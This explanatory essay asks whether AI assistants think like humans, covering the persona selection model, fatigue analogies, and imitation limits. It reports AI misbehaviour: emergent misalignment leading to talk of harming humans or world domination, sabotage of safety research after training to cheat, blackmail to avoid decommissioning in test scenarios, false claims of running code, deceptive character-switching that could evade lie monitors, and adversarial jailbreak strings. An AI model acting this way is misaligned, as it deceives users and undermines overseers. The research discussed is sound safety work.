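# Will powerful AI learn and think like humans, and does evidence about human behaviour apply to it?

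## What does it mean for an AI to be human-like, and when does evidence about people apply to it?

An AI system is human-like to the degree that it resembles people in what it does or how it works. This became a practical question with large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from human writing and often behave like the people who wrote it. They apologise, express frustration and make some of the same reasoning errors. Researchers in psychology, economics and history have gathered a lot of evidence about how people act. Whether that evidence can help predict the behaviour of AI systems, including future ones far more capable than any person, depends on how those systems resemble people and what causes the resemblance.

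### How developers make an assistant

Developers make an assistant in two stages, the first of which is pre-training. It starts with a huge body of mostly human text and a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the network becomes a base model, which is good at predicting how documents continue.

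Predicting text well takes considerable ability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires a method of multiplication. Continuing a story about two colleagues competing for the same job requires some model of what each of them wants and believes. They use "persona" to mean a character that a language model can simulate this way. A base model can even serve as a crude assistant if the developer lays out a document as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and has the model fill in the assistant's lines.

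Post-training is all the training after pre-training, and it combines imitation learning with reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the developer supplies demonstrations, such as good answers to users' requests, and trains the model to produce what the demonstrator would have produced. Pre-training is also imitation learning, with the whole body of text as the demonstration. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. The grades can come from people who compare answers or, for tasks like arithmetic and coding, from an automatic check, which doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reach the answer.

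Imitation training makes a model more likely to do what a person would do, while reinforcement learning makes it more likely to do whatever scores well, which may or may not be something a person would do. In practice the two effects are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a base model that has already learned many human habits, and when people grade the outputs, the scores reflect their tastes.

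Marks and colleagues also distinguish the Assistant, the persona whose replies the user reads, from the language model that produces those replies. On their theory, the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines a persona that the model already learned in pre-training. A claim can be true of the Assistant but false of the model, just as a well-rested playwright can write an exhausted character.

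### Four kinds of likeness

An AI system can resemble people in its behaviour, in its representations (the patterns of internal activity that encode a thing or an idea), in its step-by-step computation, or in how it learns. People arguing about AI often treat one kind of resemblance as if it implied another, usually taking human-like behaviour to imply the rest.

Similarities in behaviour are the easiest to find. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4's probability estimates break the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. Language models also share the human tendency to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is agreeable. But the same survey also describes behaviour that is not human-like. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time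 if the answer was 29, probably because "30" appears more often in text.

Language models and human brains also have similarities in their representations, which let researchers partly predict recorded brain activity from a model's internal activity. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) observes that this works for several network designs that process text in quite different ways, and that there is no agreement on which design fits best. Similar representations therefore don't settle whether a model and a brain perform the same computation. The paper also contrasts how they learn: brains learn continually over a lifetime with moderate resources, while models make repeated passes over enormous collections of text and often lose old skills when they acquire new ones.

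The standard way to distinguish such claims comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In a 1982 book on vision, he argued that fully understanding any information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels: the problem it solves and why, the procedure it uses (including how it represents its inputs and outputs), and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. A pocket calculator and a laptop both give 42 for 37 plus 5, so they solve the same problem, but they typically use different procedures. The calculator, as Marr noted, typically works directly in decimal digits. A general-purpose computer converts the numbers to binary, where 37 is 100101, adds them and converts the result back. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be using the same procedure as a shop's cash register,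 on completely different machinery.

As long as both devices add correctly, their answers don't reveal the difference in procedure. The difference shows at the limits of their performance, where different algorithms, in Marr's words, "tend to fail in radically different ways". Many computer programs, for example, add 0.1 and 0.2 and get 0.30000000000000004, because binary has no exact form for one tenth, while a decimal calculator gets 0.3. Someone who had only watched the two add whole numbers would have no reason to expect different results. Forecasts about powerful AI that rest on how today's assistants behave in ordinary conversation could miss differences for the same reason.

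Marr's levels do not correspond exactly to the four kinds of likeness. Representation and computation both belong to his middle level, and learning belongs to none of his levels because it concerns how a system came to have its procedure. Tosato and colleagues treat even matching representations as evidence about the top level only.

### Three routes from people to models

There are three possible reasons why a language model would do what psychologists have found people do in a given situation. Most disputes over whether evidence about people applies to AI depend on which of these reasons is the right one.

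When a model behaves like a person, it may have copied the behaviour from text. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Claude has no ancestors or body. It learned these phrases from text that people wrote.

An AI may also resemble people because they face the same task and it requires the same solution. Marr's cash register is an example. Buying nothing should cost nothing, a refund should cancel a purchase, and the total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order or split into two piles and paid for separately. Together these conditions define addition, so any till that meets them has to add, but it could do so in decimal or binary. A shared task therefore lets us predict what a system will do, but we can predict how it will do it much less confidently.

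A model may also be human-like in sharing the mechanism that causes a person's behaviour. People can match any colour with a suitable mixture of three primaries, and Marr traces this to the three types of cone in the human eye. The finding applies to another system only if that system has an equivalent of the three types of cone. It would not hold for a camera with four kinds of sensor, however well the camera distinguished red from green.

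### A worked example: tired people make more mistakes

There is good evidence that fatigue makes people worse at paying attention. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection*, a review, reports that mentally fatigued people do worse on tasks that need vigilance, sustained attention or divided attention. Lack of sleep has a similar effect. MIT News' *This is your brain without sleep* describes an experiment in which Laura Lewis, Zinong Yang and colleagues tested 26 volunteers twice, once rested and once after a night without sleep. In one task, the volunteers watched a cross on a screen and pressed a button whenever it turned into a square. Without sleep, they reacted more slowly and missed some of the changes. Whether to expect the same of a language model is a separate question.

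A model might make the mistakes of a tired person by copying human writing, which contains many examples of exhausted people making slips. If it continues the diary of a doctor at the end of a double shift, it may well include slips, even though nothing in the model has tired. The effect would come from the wording of the prompt, so it would be as strong in the first minute of a conversation as in the tenth hour. The closest experiment, *StressPrompt* (2024), tested stress instead of fatigue. Models performed best when prompts described moderate stress and worse when they described low or high stress, a pattern similar to that in people.

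But a model can imitate a person without reproducing that person's limits. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six models to answer a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil of ten or eleven, and added that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils in grades four to six got about 69% right. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5%, and within the Gemini family the more capable model was further from the children. Even random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than the models did. All six models had been post-trained as helpful assistants, so the result does not settle what a pure text predictor would do. Still, predictions that assume a model copies people seem likely to fail in situations that human text seldom describes, and wherever training rewards correct answers more than humanlike ones. Both conditions become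 more common as models become more capable.

Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by letting the simulated pupil keep only a limited number of statements from the text and making the model answer from those alone. In effect, they gave the model a rough version of the human mechanism, a small working memory, instead of relying on the copied persona.

The same-task route needs a theory of what fatigue is for. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* summarises one from Kurzban and colleagues, in which attention spent on one task is unavailable for others and the feeling of fatigue is a signal to switch to something more worthwhile. *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* explains that, in this model, the expected benefit of full effort falls as a person gains experience of a task, the forgone alternatives weigh more heavily, and performance drops.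 An AI agent with fixed computing resources and a queue of jobs faces a similar problem. It might acquire something that serves the same function as fatigue, reducing effort on a task that is no longer worthwhile, even if no human had ever written about being tired.

That prediction depends on the scarcity. If the operator can start a second copy of the agent for the other jobs, the agent gives up little by staying on the first, and the pressure to switch mostly goes away. A more capable system should find good solutions more reliably, which favours the prediction wherever switching is the best policy. But if fatigue is a workaround for a specifically human shortage, ability and hardware will remove the need for it. The theory may also be wrong about people, since rival accounts hold that effort drains some mental resource, or that repetition reduces motivation.

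The shared-mechanism route depends on what physically happens in a tired person. MIT News reports that in the sleep experiment, cerebrospinal fluid flowed out of the brain when attention failed and flowed back when it recovered. This flow normally happens during sleep, when it helps clear waste. The cause of tiredness after a long day of hard thinking is less certain. Wiehler and colleagues proposed that glutamate, a signalling chemical, builds up outside the brain's cells, after finding a difference of 10–11% between people doing demanding and undemanding work. Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, calculated that a build-up of that size outside the cells would be about a hundred times the level that kills neurons. Language models have neither cerebrospinal fluid nor glutamate, so on either account this route gives no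 reason to expect them to tire.

Yet models do get worse over long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were near-perfect on the first step. By turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This decline looks very much like fatigue, but errors in the conversation history contribute to it. When the researchers planted more wrong answers in the history, models did worse on later turns, and larger models were no more immune. A model trained to continue text continues a record full of errors with more errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related pattern in seven models on hard science questions. When they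 chose wrongly after a conversation with mistakes in it, more than 75% of the wrong choices repeated one of those mistakes.

A second cause is the length of the text. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) uses the human term "fatigue" for what happened in nine fairly small models during long outputs. The models gave less and less weight to the original instructions, their internal state drifted, and the text tended towards repetition. Part of the explanation is that a fixed total of attention has to spread over more and more tokens.

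People and models can both show what is called fatigue, but the mechanisms differ, and so do the remedies. A tired person needs rest, whereas a pause does nothing for a model. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the earlier turns does help. The pattern of failure also differs. People lapse on monotonous tasks like watching a cross, but *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models could keep a counter that only went up by one, even at sizes where they failed to keep a running total.

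A change in training ended the likeness between models and tired people. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer kept a steady accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. A prediction based on a shared mechanism should hold in new situations and at higher levels of ability until someone removes the mechanism. Here, people and models never shared one. The forecast that models make more mistakes late in a long task was correct for many systems of 2025, but anyone who based it on an analogy with tired people was right by luck and had no way to tell when it would stop being true.

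### Two claims to test

One claim is that today's AI behaves like people mostly because it imitates them, and human limits shaped their behaviour. If so, the likeness should weaken wherever training stops rewarding it. Human-like behaviour in systems trained without human examples would be evidence against the claim, because it would suggest that the likeness comes from a task or mechanism that AI and people share.

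The other claim is that systems which learn differently will do things no persona has shown. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the paper by Marks and colleagues, notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and expects it to keep growing. It says that longer post-training might make AI less persona-like. The claim would be weakened if systems with very heavy reinforcement learning still behaved like a recognisable character from human writing, even at the edge of their abilities.

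## Why do AI assistants behave like people?

The persona selection model is the most developed account of why assistants resemble people. Marks and colleagues published it in February 2026 and don't claim its ideas are original. In 2022 Jacob Andreas argued that a model that predicts text well has to infer what the writer believes and wants. The same year, the pseudonymous researcher janus described base models as simulators that can run many characters without being any of them. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed treating what a chatbot says about itself as role play. In 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that developers had asked models to play an assistant whose character nobody had properly written, so the models had to fill it in.

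### How training selects a character

Pre-training gives a model many characters it can write and a sense of how likely each one is to appear in a given document. In a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant, the assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative, and the base model assigns some probability to each. Post-training examples then serve as evidence about which character the Assistant is. When an example shows the Assistant giving a certain answer to a request, training raises the probability of characters who would have answered that way and lowers the probability of the others, which leaves a narrower range of characters. On this theory, a good way to predict what an assistant will do is to ask what that sort of character would do.

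Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. It multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by how much more probable the observation is under the first than under the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that its Assistant is malicious rather than well-meaning. If a malicious programmer hides a security hole in half of all jobs, and a well-meaning one leaves such a hole in one job out of a hundred, each hole multiplies the odds of malice by 50. The odds are about 1 to 20 after one example and about 5 to 2 in favour of malice after a second.

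Real training adjusts the numbers in a network and does not carry out this calculation. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the idea, that a post-trained model is just a base model that has taken in more evidence, is somewhat too strong.

This version of the theory has three qualifications. First, post-training can teach new skills. For example, no character in the pre-training text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. Second, the character can change with the context. A long prompt full of examples in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests makes it likely to agree to the next one. Third, the model can stop playing the character. When a user tells them to repeat one word many times, some assistants eventually start producing text that resembles their training data.

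### Insecure code and other surprises

The best-known evidence for the theory is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to complete coding tasks with insecure code. In one example, a user building a telehealth app needs a few missing lines to read patients' insurance details. The reply in the training data loads the details with a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted input, and doesn't tell the user about the risk. After training on examples like this, models sometimes said they wanted to harm humans or take over the world, in conversations unrelated to code.

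According to the persona account, the model learned what sort of person slips security holes into other people's software. Such a person may be malicious, subversive or just sarcastic, and all of these traits also show up outside programming.

The effect disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. The code is essentially the same, so the difference is hard to explain if training simply strengthens whatever the model wrote. In the terms of the worked example, a well-meaning programmer and a malicious one would both comply with such a request, so compliance multiplies the odds by about one. Anthropic saw the same pattern when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference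 between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

One can reasonably object to counting this as support. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the trained models had become clumsy but harmless, defenders of the theory could have said it predicted that too. They can reply that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, since roughly a sixth of them insert, unasked, a command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. The theory also requires only that training make malice a more likely explanation than it was before, not the most likely one. That seems right about the direction of the change, but the theory doesn't predict its size.

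A related experiment is harder to explain in other ways. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying there were 38 US states. Another model, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one of the first film when told that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set.

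A model can also learn about its character from plain descriptions. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although no training example had demonstrated this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, where they trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how the models should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, since the same evidence leads to different conclusions from different starting points.

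Assistants also describe themselves in ways that developers had no evident reason to train. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are the stock example of what a rogue AI might want, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in them. So the theory predicts that assistants will resemble characters in text, including some that are not people.

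### What researchers have found inside the models

If post-training selects among existing characters, the Assistant should use the same internal mechanisms as other characters. Much of the evidence on this comes from sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that break a model's internal activity into features. Each feature is a direction in that activity that stands for a recognisable concept, and only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the post-trained version, which suggests that most of the concepts remain after post-training.

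Several of these features respond both to the Assistant's own situation and to stories. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when either Claude or a character in a story faces an ethical dilemma. Other features, for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, are normally active on text where people show those traits. When Templeton and colleagues (2024) artificially strengthened these features, the Assistant began to show the traits too.

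Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They found features that became more active in the misaligned versions of the model. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. Turning it up produced more misbehaviour and turning it down produced less. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model could already write.

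Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to a model's activity brings out the trait. The evil vector breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which are active on pre-training text about those things. Instructions in a prompt, examples in a conversation and further training all move a model along the same vectors. So training changes the model's character in much the same way as a prompt that describes a different character, as one would expect if both select a persona.

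Lu and colleagues mapped where the Assistant lies among all these characters and found an "Assistant axis", a direction in the model's internal activity with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human types. When they pushed a model towards the other end, it seemed to lose its identity as an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, also made the model drift that way, though less far, and its behaviour became less like the Assistant's. The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. Post-training therefore did not create the axis, but it did determine where the model normally sits on it.

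This is good evidence that assistants reuse what they learned from text about people, but Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate how much they reuse. Features learned in pre-training could be easier to interpret than features learned later, so the ones researchers can identify would disproportionately come from pre-training.

### Mistakes no person would make

Some errors don't seem to belong to any character. Models with advanced mathematical ability have given wrong answers such as that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's limits as an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. The author may also have chosen the number for a reason unrelated to the character, such as to send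 a coded message through the digits in the book. Only this last kind of explanation would count against the theory, because the author would no longer be trying to portray the character. A model that miscounts the r's is more like an author who doesn't know the answer. The Assistant means to count them, as a person would, but the model can't write a character who counts correctly.

This reply could make it impossible for any mistake to count against the theory, because it treats human-like mistakes as evidence of a persona and all other mistakes as signs of the author's limits. But it also makes predictions that researchers could test. An author's ignorance affects every character, so a mistake caused by ignorance should also appear when the model writes as someone else, or when it continues an ordinary document with no Assistant in it. The mistake should also become rarer as models become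 more capable. If only the Assistant makes a mistake, and other characters written by the same model get the answer right, ignorance can't be the reason.

Letter counting would probably pass this test, because models receive text as tokens instead of letters, which handicaps any character they write. A different case looks worse for the theory. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that it does, then answered "No", and then corrected itself. The model could clearly do the sum. Marks and colleagues suggest that it was combining two ideas of the Assistant, one who knows arithmetic and one who says no to simple yes-or-no questions because they are probably tricks. That is possible, but they offer this explanation after the fact. A simpler explanation, which involves no character, is that post-training left the model with a habit of answering "No" to such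 questions.

Automated searches have also found strings of near-gibberish that cause a model to comply when they are added to a harmful request. It seems very unlikely that the model takes the gibberish as a sign of a more compliant Assistant. Marks and colleagues compare it to changing how a character behaves by getting the story's author drunk. If they are right, even someone who knew the Assistant's character perfectly could not use that knowledge to predict which strings will work. Forecasts based on the character cover what the Assistant will try to do but miss many of the ways it can fail.

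The theory would be in serious doubt if an assistant regularly did things that no character in its training text would do, and those things served some goal well. Its authors' limits would not explain behaviour that is both strange and competent.

### Where the goals are

Even if the Assistant is a character, other parts of the system might have goals of their own. On one view, the model itself is a non-human agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People who hold this view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. If they are right, the Assistant's good conduct is weak evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar or extreme situations, because it could drop the character and pursue something else. Traces of its goals might also appear when it isn't playing the Assistant.

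The opposite view treats the model as a neutral simulator that runs characters, such as the Assistant, the way an operating system runs programs. Only the characters have goals, so someone who completely understood the Assistant would understand everything the system was trying to do. If this view is right, the model should continue documents much as a base model does when it is not in a dialogue with a user.

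An intermediate possibility between these is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch to a different personality when boredom becomes likely. None of the personalities has the goal of keeping the user engaged, but the system as a whole acts as if it did. Its behaviour at any moment would look like that of some character, and only the pattern of switching would reveal the goal. That goal should be easy to guess from the training, and the mechanism may stop working in situations very different from those in training.

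Such a mechanism could deceive people even if the model never writes a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write a character who knows the results and lies about them, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. The switch would still mislead the user, but no character would have lied. Evidence about how people lie would do little to help predict this, and a monitor that looks for the internal signs of lying might well miss it.

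There are reasons to expect training to reuse characters instead of building a new agent. The model can already write characters with all kinds of goals, and developers mostly reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show. Adapting an existing character is then the easy solution, much as evolution adapted one ancestor's forelimb for many purposes. A later section discusses whether this still holds when reinforcement learning makes up far more of the training.

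The direct evidence doesn't settle whether the assistant hides an agent with strong goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued as if they came from a data field in a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. This counts somewhat against such an agent, though one that was good at hiding would behave the same way.

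More surprisingly, Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to predict that a coin will land on the side that gives it a task it likes. In one test, they wrote a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it came up heads, the model would have to work out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of its favourite tasks. If it came up tails, it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible, one of its least favourite. The message stopped just before the result, and the model filled in the next word. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers found the same tendency across 50 versions, which combined five liked and five disliked tasks and swapped which one went with heads. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

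The model was continuing the user's message, so a pure simulator of text should have treated the coin as fair. Each of the rival views can explain why the model did not. A hidden agent may have taken on the Assistant's preferences. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, including its users' lines. Or the model may have learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. The second explanation seems the simplest, since it requires no new agent. Marks and colleagues built the test from tasks they already knew Claude liked or disliked, so it could not have revealed a goal that the Assistant lacks.

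Researchers have also looked for features that exist only after post-training. In the setting that Minder and colleagues (2025) studied, these made up less than 1% of all features. They often concern refusals, responses to false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate the user's turns from the Assistant's. Their existence shows that post-training does more than reweight the base model's characters. The low percentage is only limited reassurance, because it doesn't measure the features' influence, and a mechanism for switching characters might need very few. But most of the new features that researchers can describe look like additions to the Assistant rather than the goals of something behind it.

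### Training a character on purpose

The theory also predicts that developers can improve an assistant's behaviour widely by changing what its training implies about its character. This is easier to test than where goals reside. Tice and colleagues (2026) found some support for the prediction by adding descriptions of AI systems to pre-training text. Assistants behaved worse after training on more descriptions of badly behaved AIs, and better after training on more descriptions of well-behaved ones.

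*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested several ways of doing this with older Claude models. It measured how they behaved in fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do something unethical. In one scenario, the agent learns from company emails that it is about to be decommissioned and that an employee involved in the decommissioning is having an affair, so it could blackmail the employee. In others, it has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time on average.

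The obvious remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it reached about 1%. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. This worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. The quality of the advice mattered. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have.

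In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are roughly what the persona selection model predicts. Good advice with good reasons reveals much more about a character than a refusal to blackmail someone in one scenario, since many sorts of character would refuse. But Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work, and better data might help for reasons unrelated to personas.

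Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, one of the persona selection paper's three main authors, gave a more pessimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

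The two accounts are partly compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on near-copies of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues' successes were also on a limited set of tests, mostly with small and medium-sized models, while Lindsey was describing Anthropic's broader experience up to the end of 2026.

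Still, the persona selection model does not easily explain narrow effects. If training mostly settles who the Assistant is, improving its character in one context should improve its behaviour in others. Defenders can reply that the theory allows for a range of characters, and that the AI may have learned a better one for some situations while keeping an older one for the rest. Some evidence supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the scenarios when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, and even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. But if the character can change with the situation, a forecaster can't use the Assistant's behaviour in ordinary conversation to predict what it will do elsewhere without evidence that the same character will be present.

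## Does learning from human text limit a model to human ability?

If assistants behave like people because they learned from people, they might also be limited to human abilities. A student who only copies a teacher seems unlikely to overtake the teacher. If the same is true of language models, what people have achieved shows roughly how far such models can go; otherwise, it is a much weaker guide.

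The answer depends on whether "human ability" means the ability of a typical writer, the best individual in a field, or a large group of experts with years to work on a problem. It also depends on whether the question is about what a model can work out or what it writes. These can differ, just as a chess master who imitates a beginner makes poor moves but can still play well.

### The case for a limit

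*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a language model that only predicts what text would appear in the world, given the text so far. A prompt then works as a description of a situation. If the prompt is the first page of a research team's report on a problem, the model predicts the rest. As long as it is predicting people, it can only write what those people might have written. If no conceivable team could solve the problem, the most likely report is one that fails to solve it.

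The limit set by learning from human text is high. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompts could get a model to do any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish in about five years under perfect conditions. They call this level "max human". The prompt can describe writers who don't exist, so the model isn't limited to the abilities of actual writers.

Asking a model for work beyond human ability changes its prediction of who is writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to the author being a superhuman AI. Such an AI would certainly produce the requested solution, while a human team would do so one time in 100,000. Given the prompt, the odds of an AI author rise from 1:999 to about 100:1. The model then predicts what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous because the predicted AI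 may be hostile. The limit they describe is therefore on what people can safely get from a predictor, and it applies only while the predicted author is human. AI systems now write a lot of text, so newer base models have AI authors to predict as well as human ones.

### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can require more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. He suggests that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who wrote that line only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. As the primes get longer, factoring quickly becomes far harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky's point is that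 training would keep rewarding a model for getting better at factoring long after it had overtaken the list's author, though he doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers.

A lot of ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. Scientists learn their results by running an experiment, but a model has to predict the results section from the text before it. A writer can spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting mistakes can also take more skill than making them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess their errors and can play them without being equally prone to them.

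He concludes that the task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models trained on it ended up thinking as humans do. The first conclusion is a good answer to the claim that models must stop at human level because their training data did. The second needs more support, because we can't tell how a model will do a task just from knowing that the task is hard.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a reply to the post. He agreed that a predictor would eventually become much smarter than a person and think in very unhuman ways, but he argued that the training objective alone does not determine how a model does its most useful thinking. A model might work out an answer in its own way and then predict what a person would say about it. Or it might reach the answer by predicting a person's reasoning one step at a time, in which case those steps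 would work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

Christiano suggested asking a model how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same story, and comparing the forecasts. If the second method gives better forecasts, a good part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He thought each method was better in some ways, because models also have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. He expected copying human steps to be more useful for most economically valuable work, and he thought AI would transform the world well before that changed.

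We can also infer little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. Another reply to Yudkowsky gives the example of a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the games by guessing, without learning anything about codes. Real models are far from perfect prediction and have limited capacity, so training will tend to favour whatever most improves their predictions for the capacity it uses, which may well be a human habit of thought. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training also rewards models for learning trivia, such as which synonym a writer will choose.

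Yudkowsky is right that the training objective doesn't limit a model to human ability. But as Christiano points out, we can't infer from this how far above human level a given model will get, or whether it will think like a person on the way.

### People and models at the same task

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested 60 people on the task that language models train on. The participants went through passages from web pages, guessing each next token and then seeing the right answer. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

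Training rewards a model for the probability it gives to the correct token, even when it ranks another token higher. So in a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small language model, and estimated how likely each was to be real. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the participants' perplexity, a measure of uncertainty. A perplexity of 12 means being as unsure, on average, as if 12 tokens were equally likely. People did worse than even small versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

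The comparison was somewhat unfair to people, who don't normally think in tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in the first experiment shrank considerably. Some players in the second experiment found the scoring hard to understand, and people are generally bad at giving precise probabilities. Nobody has trained at this game for years, as professionals do at chess. Even so, the best human seems very unlikely to match a large model.

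GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text but worse at writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, which may require knowing obscure names and facts. The experiments therefore show that a model can outdo the people it learned from at its training task, but not that it can outdo them at the tasks people want done.

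### How a model can beat everyone it imitates

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model trained to imitate a group of experts performs better than all of them. They say the model transcends the group if its average score over a set of test questions is higher than the best expert's average.

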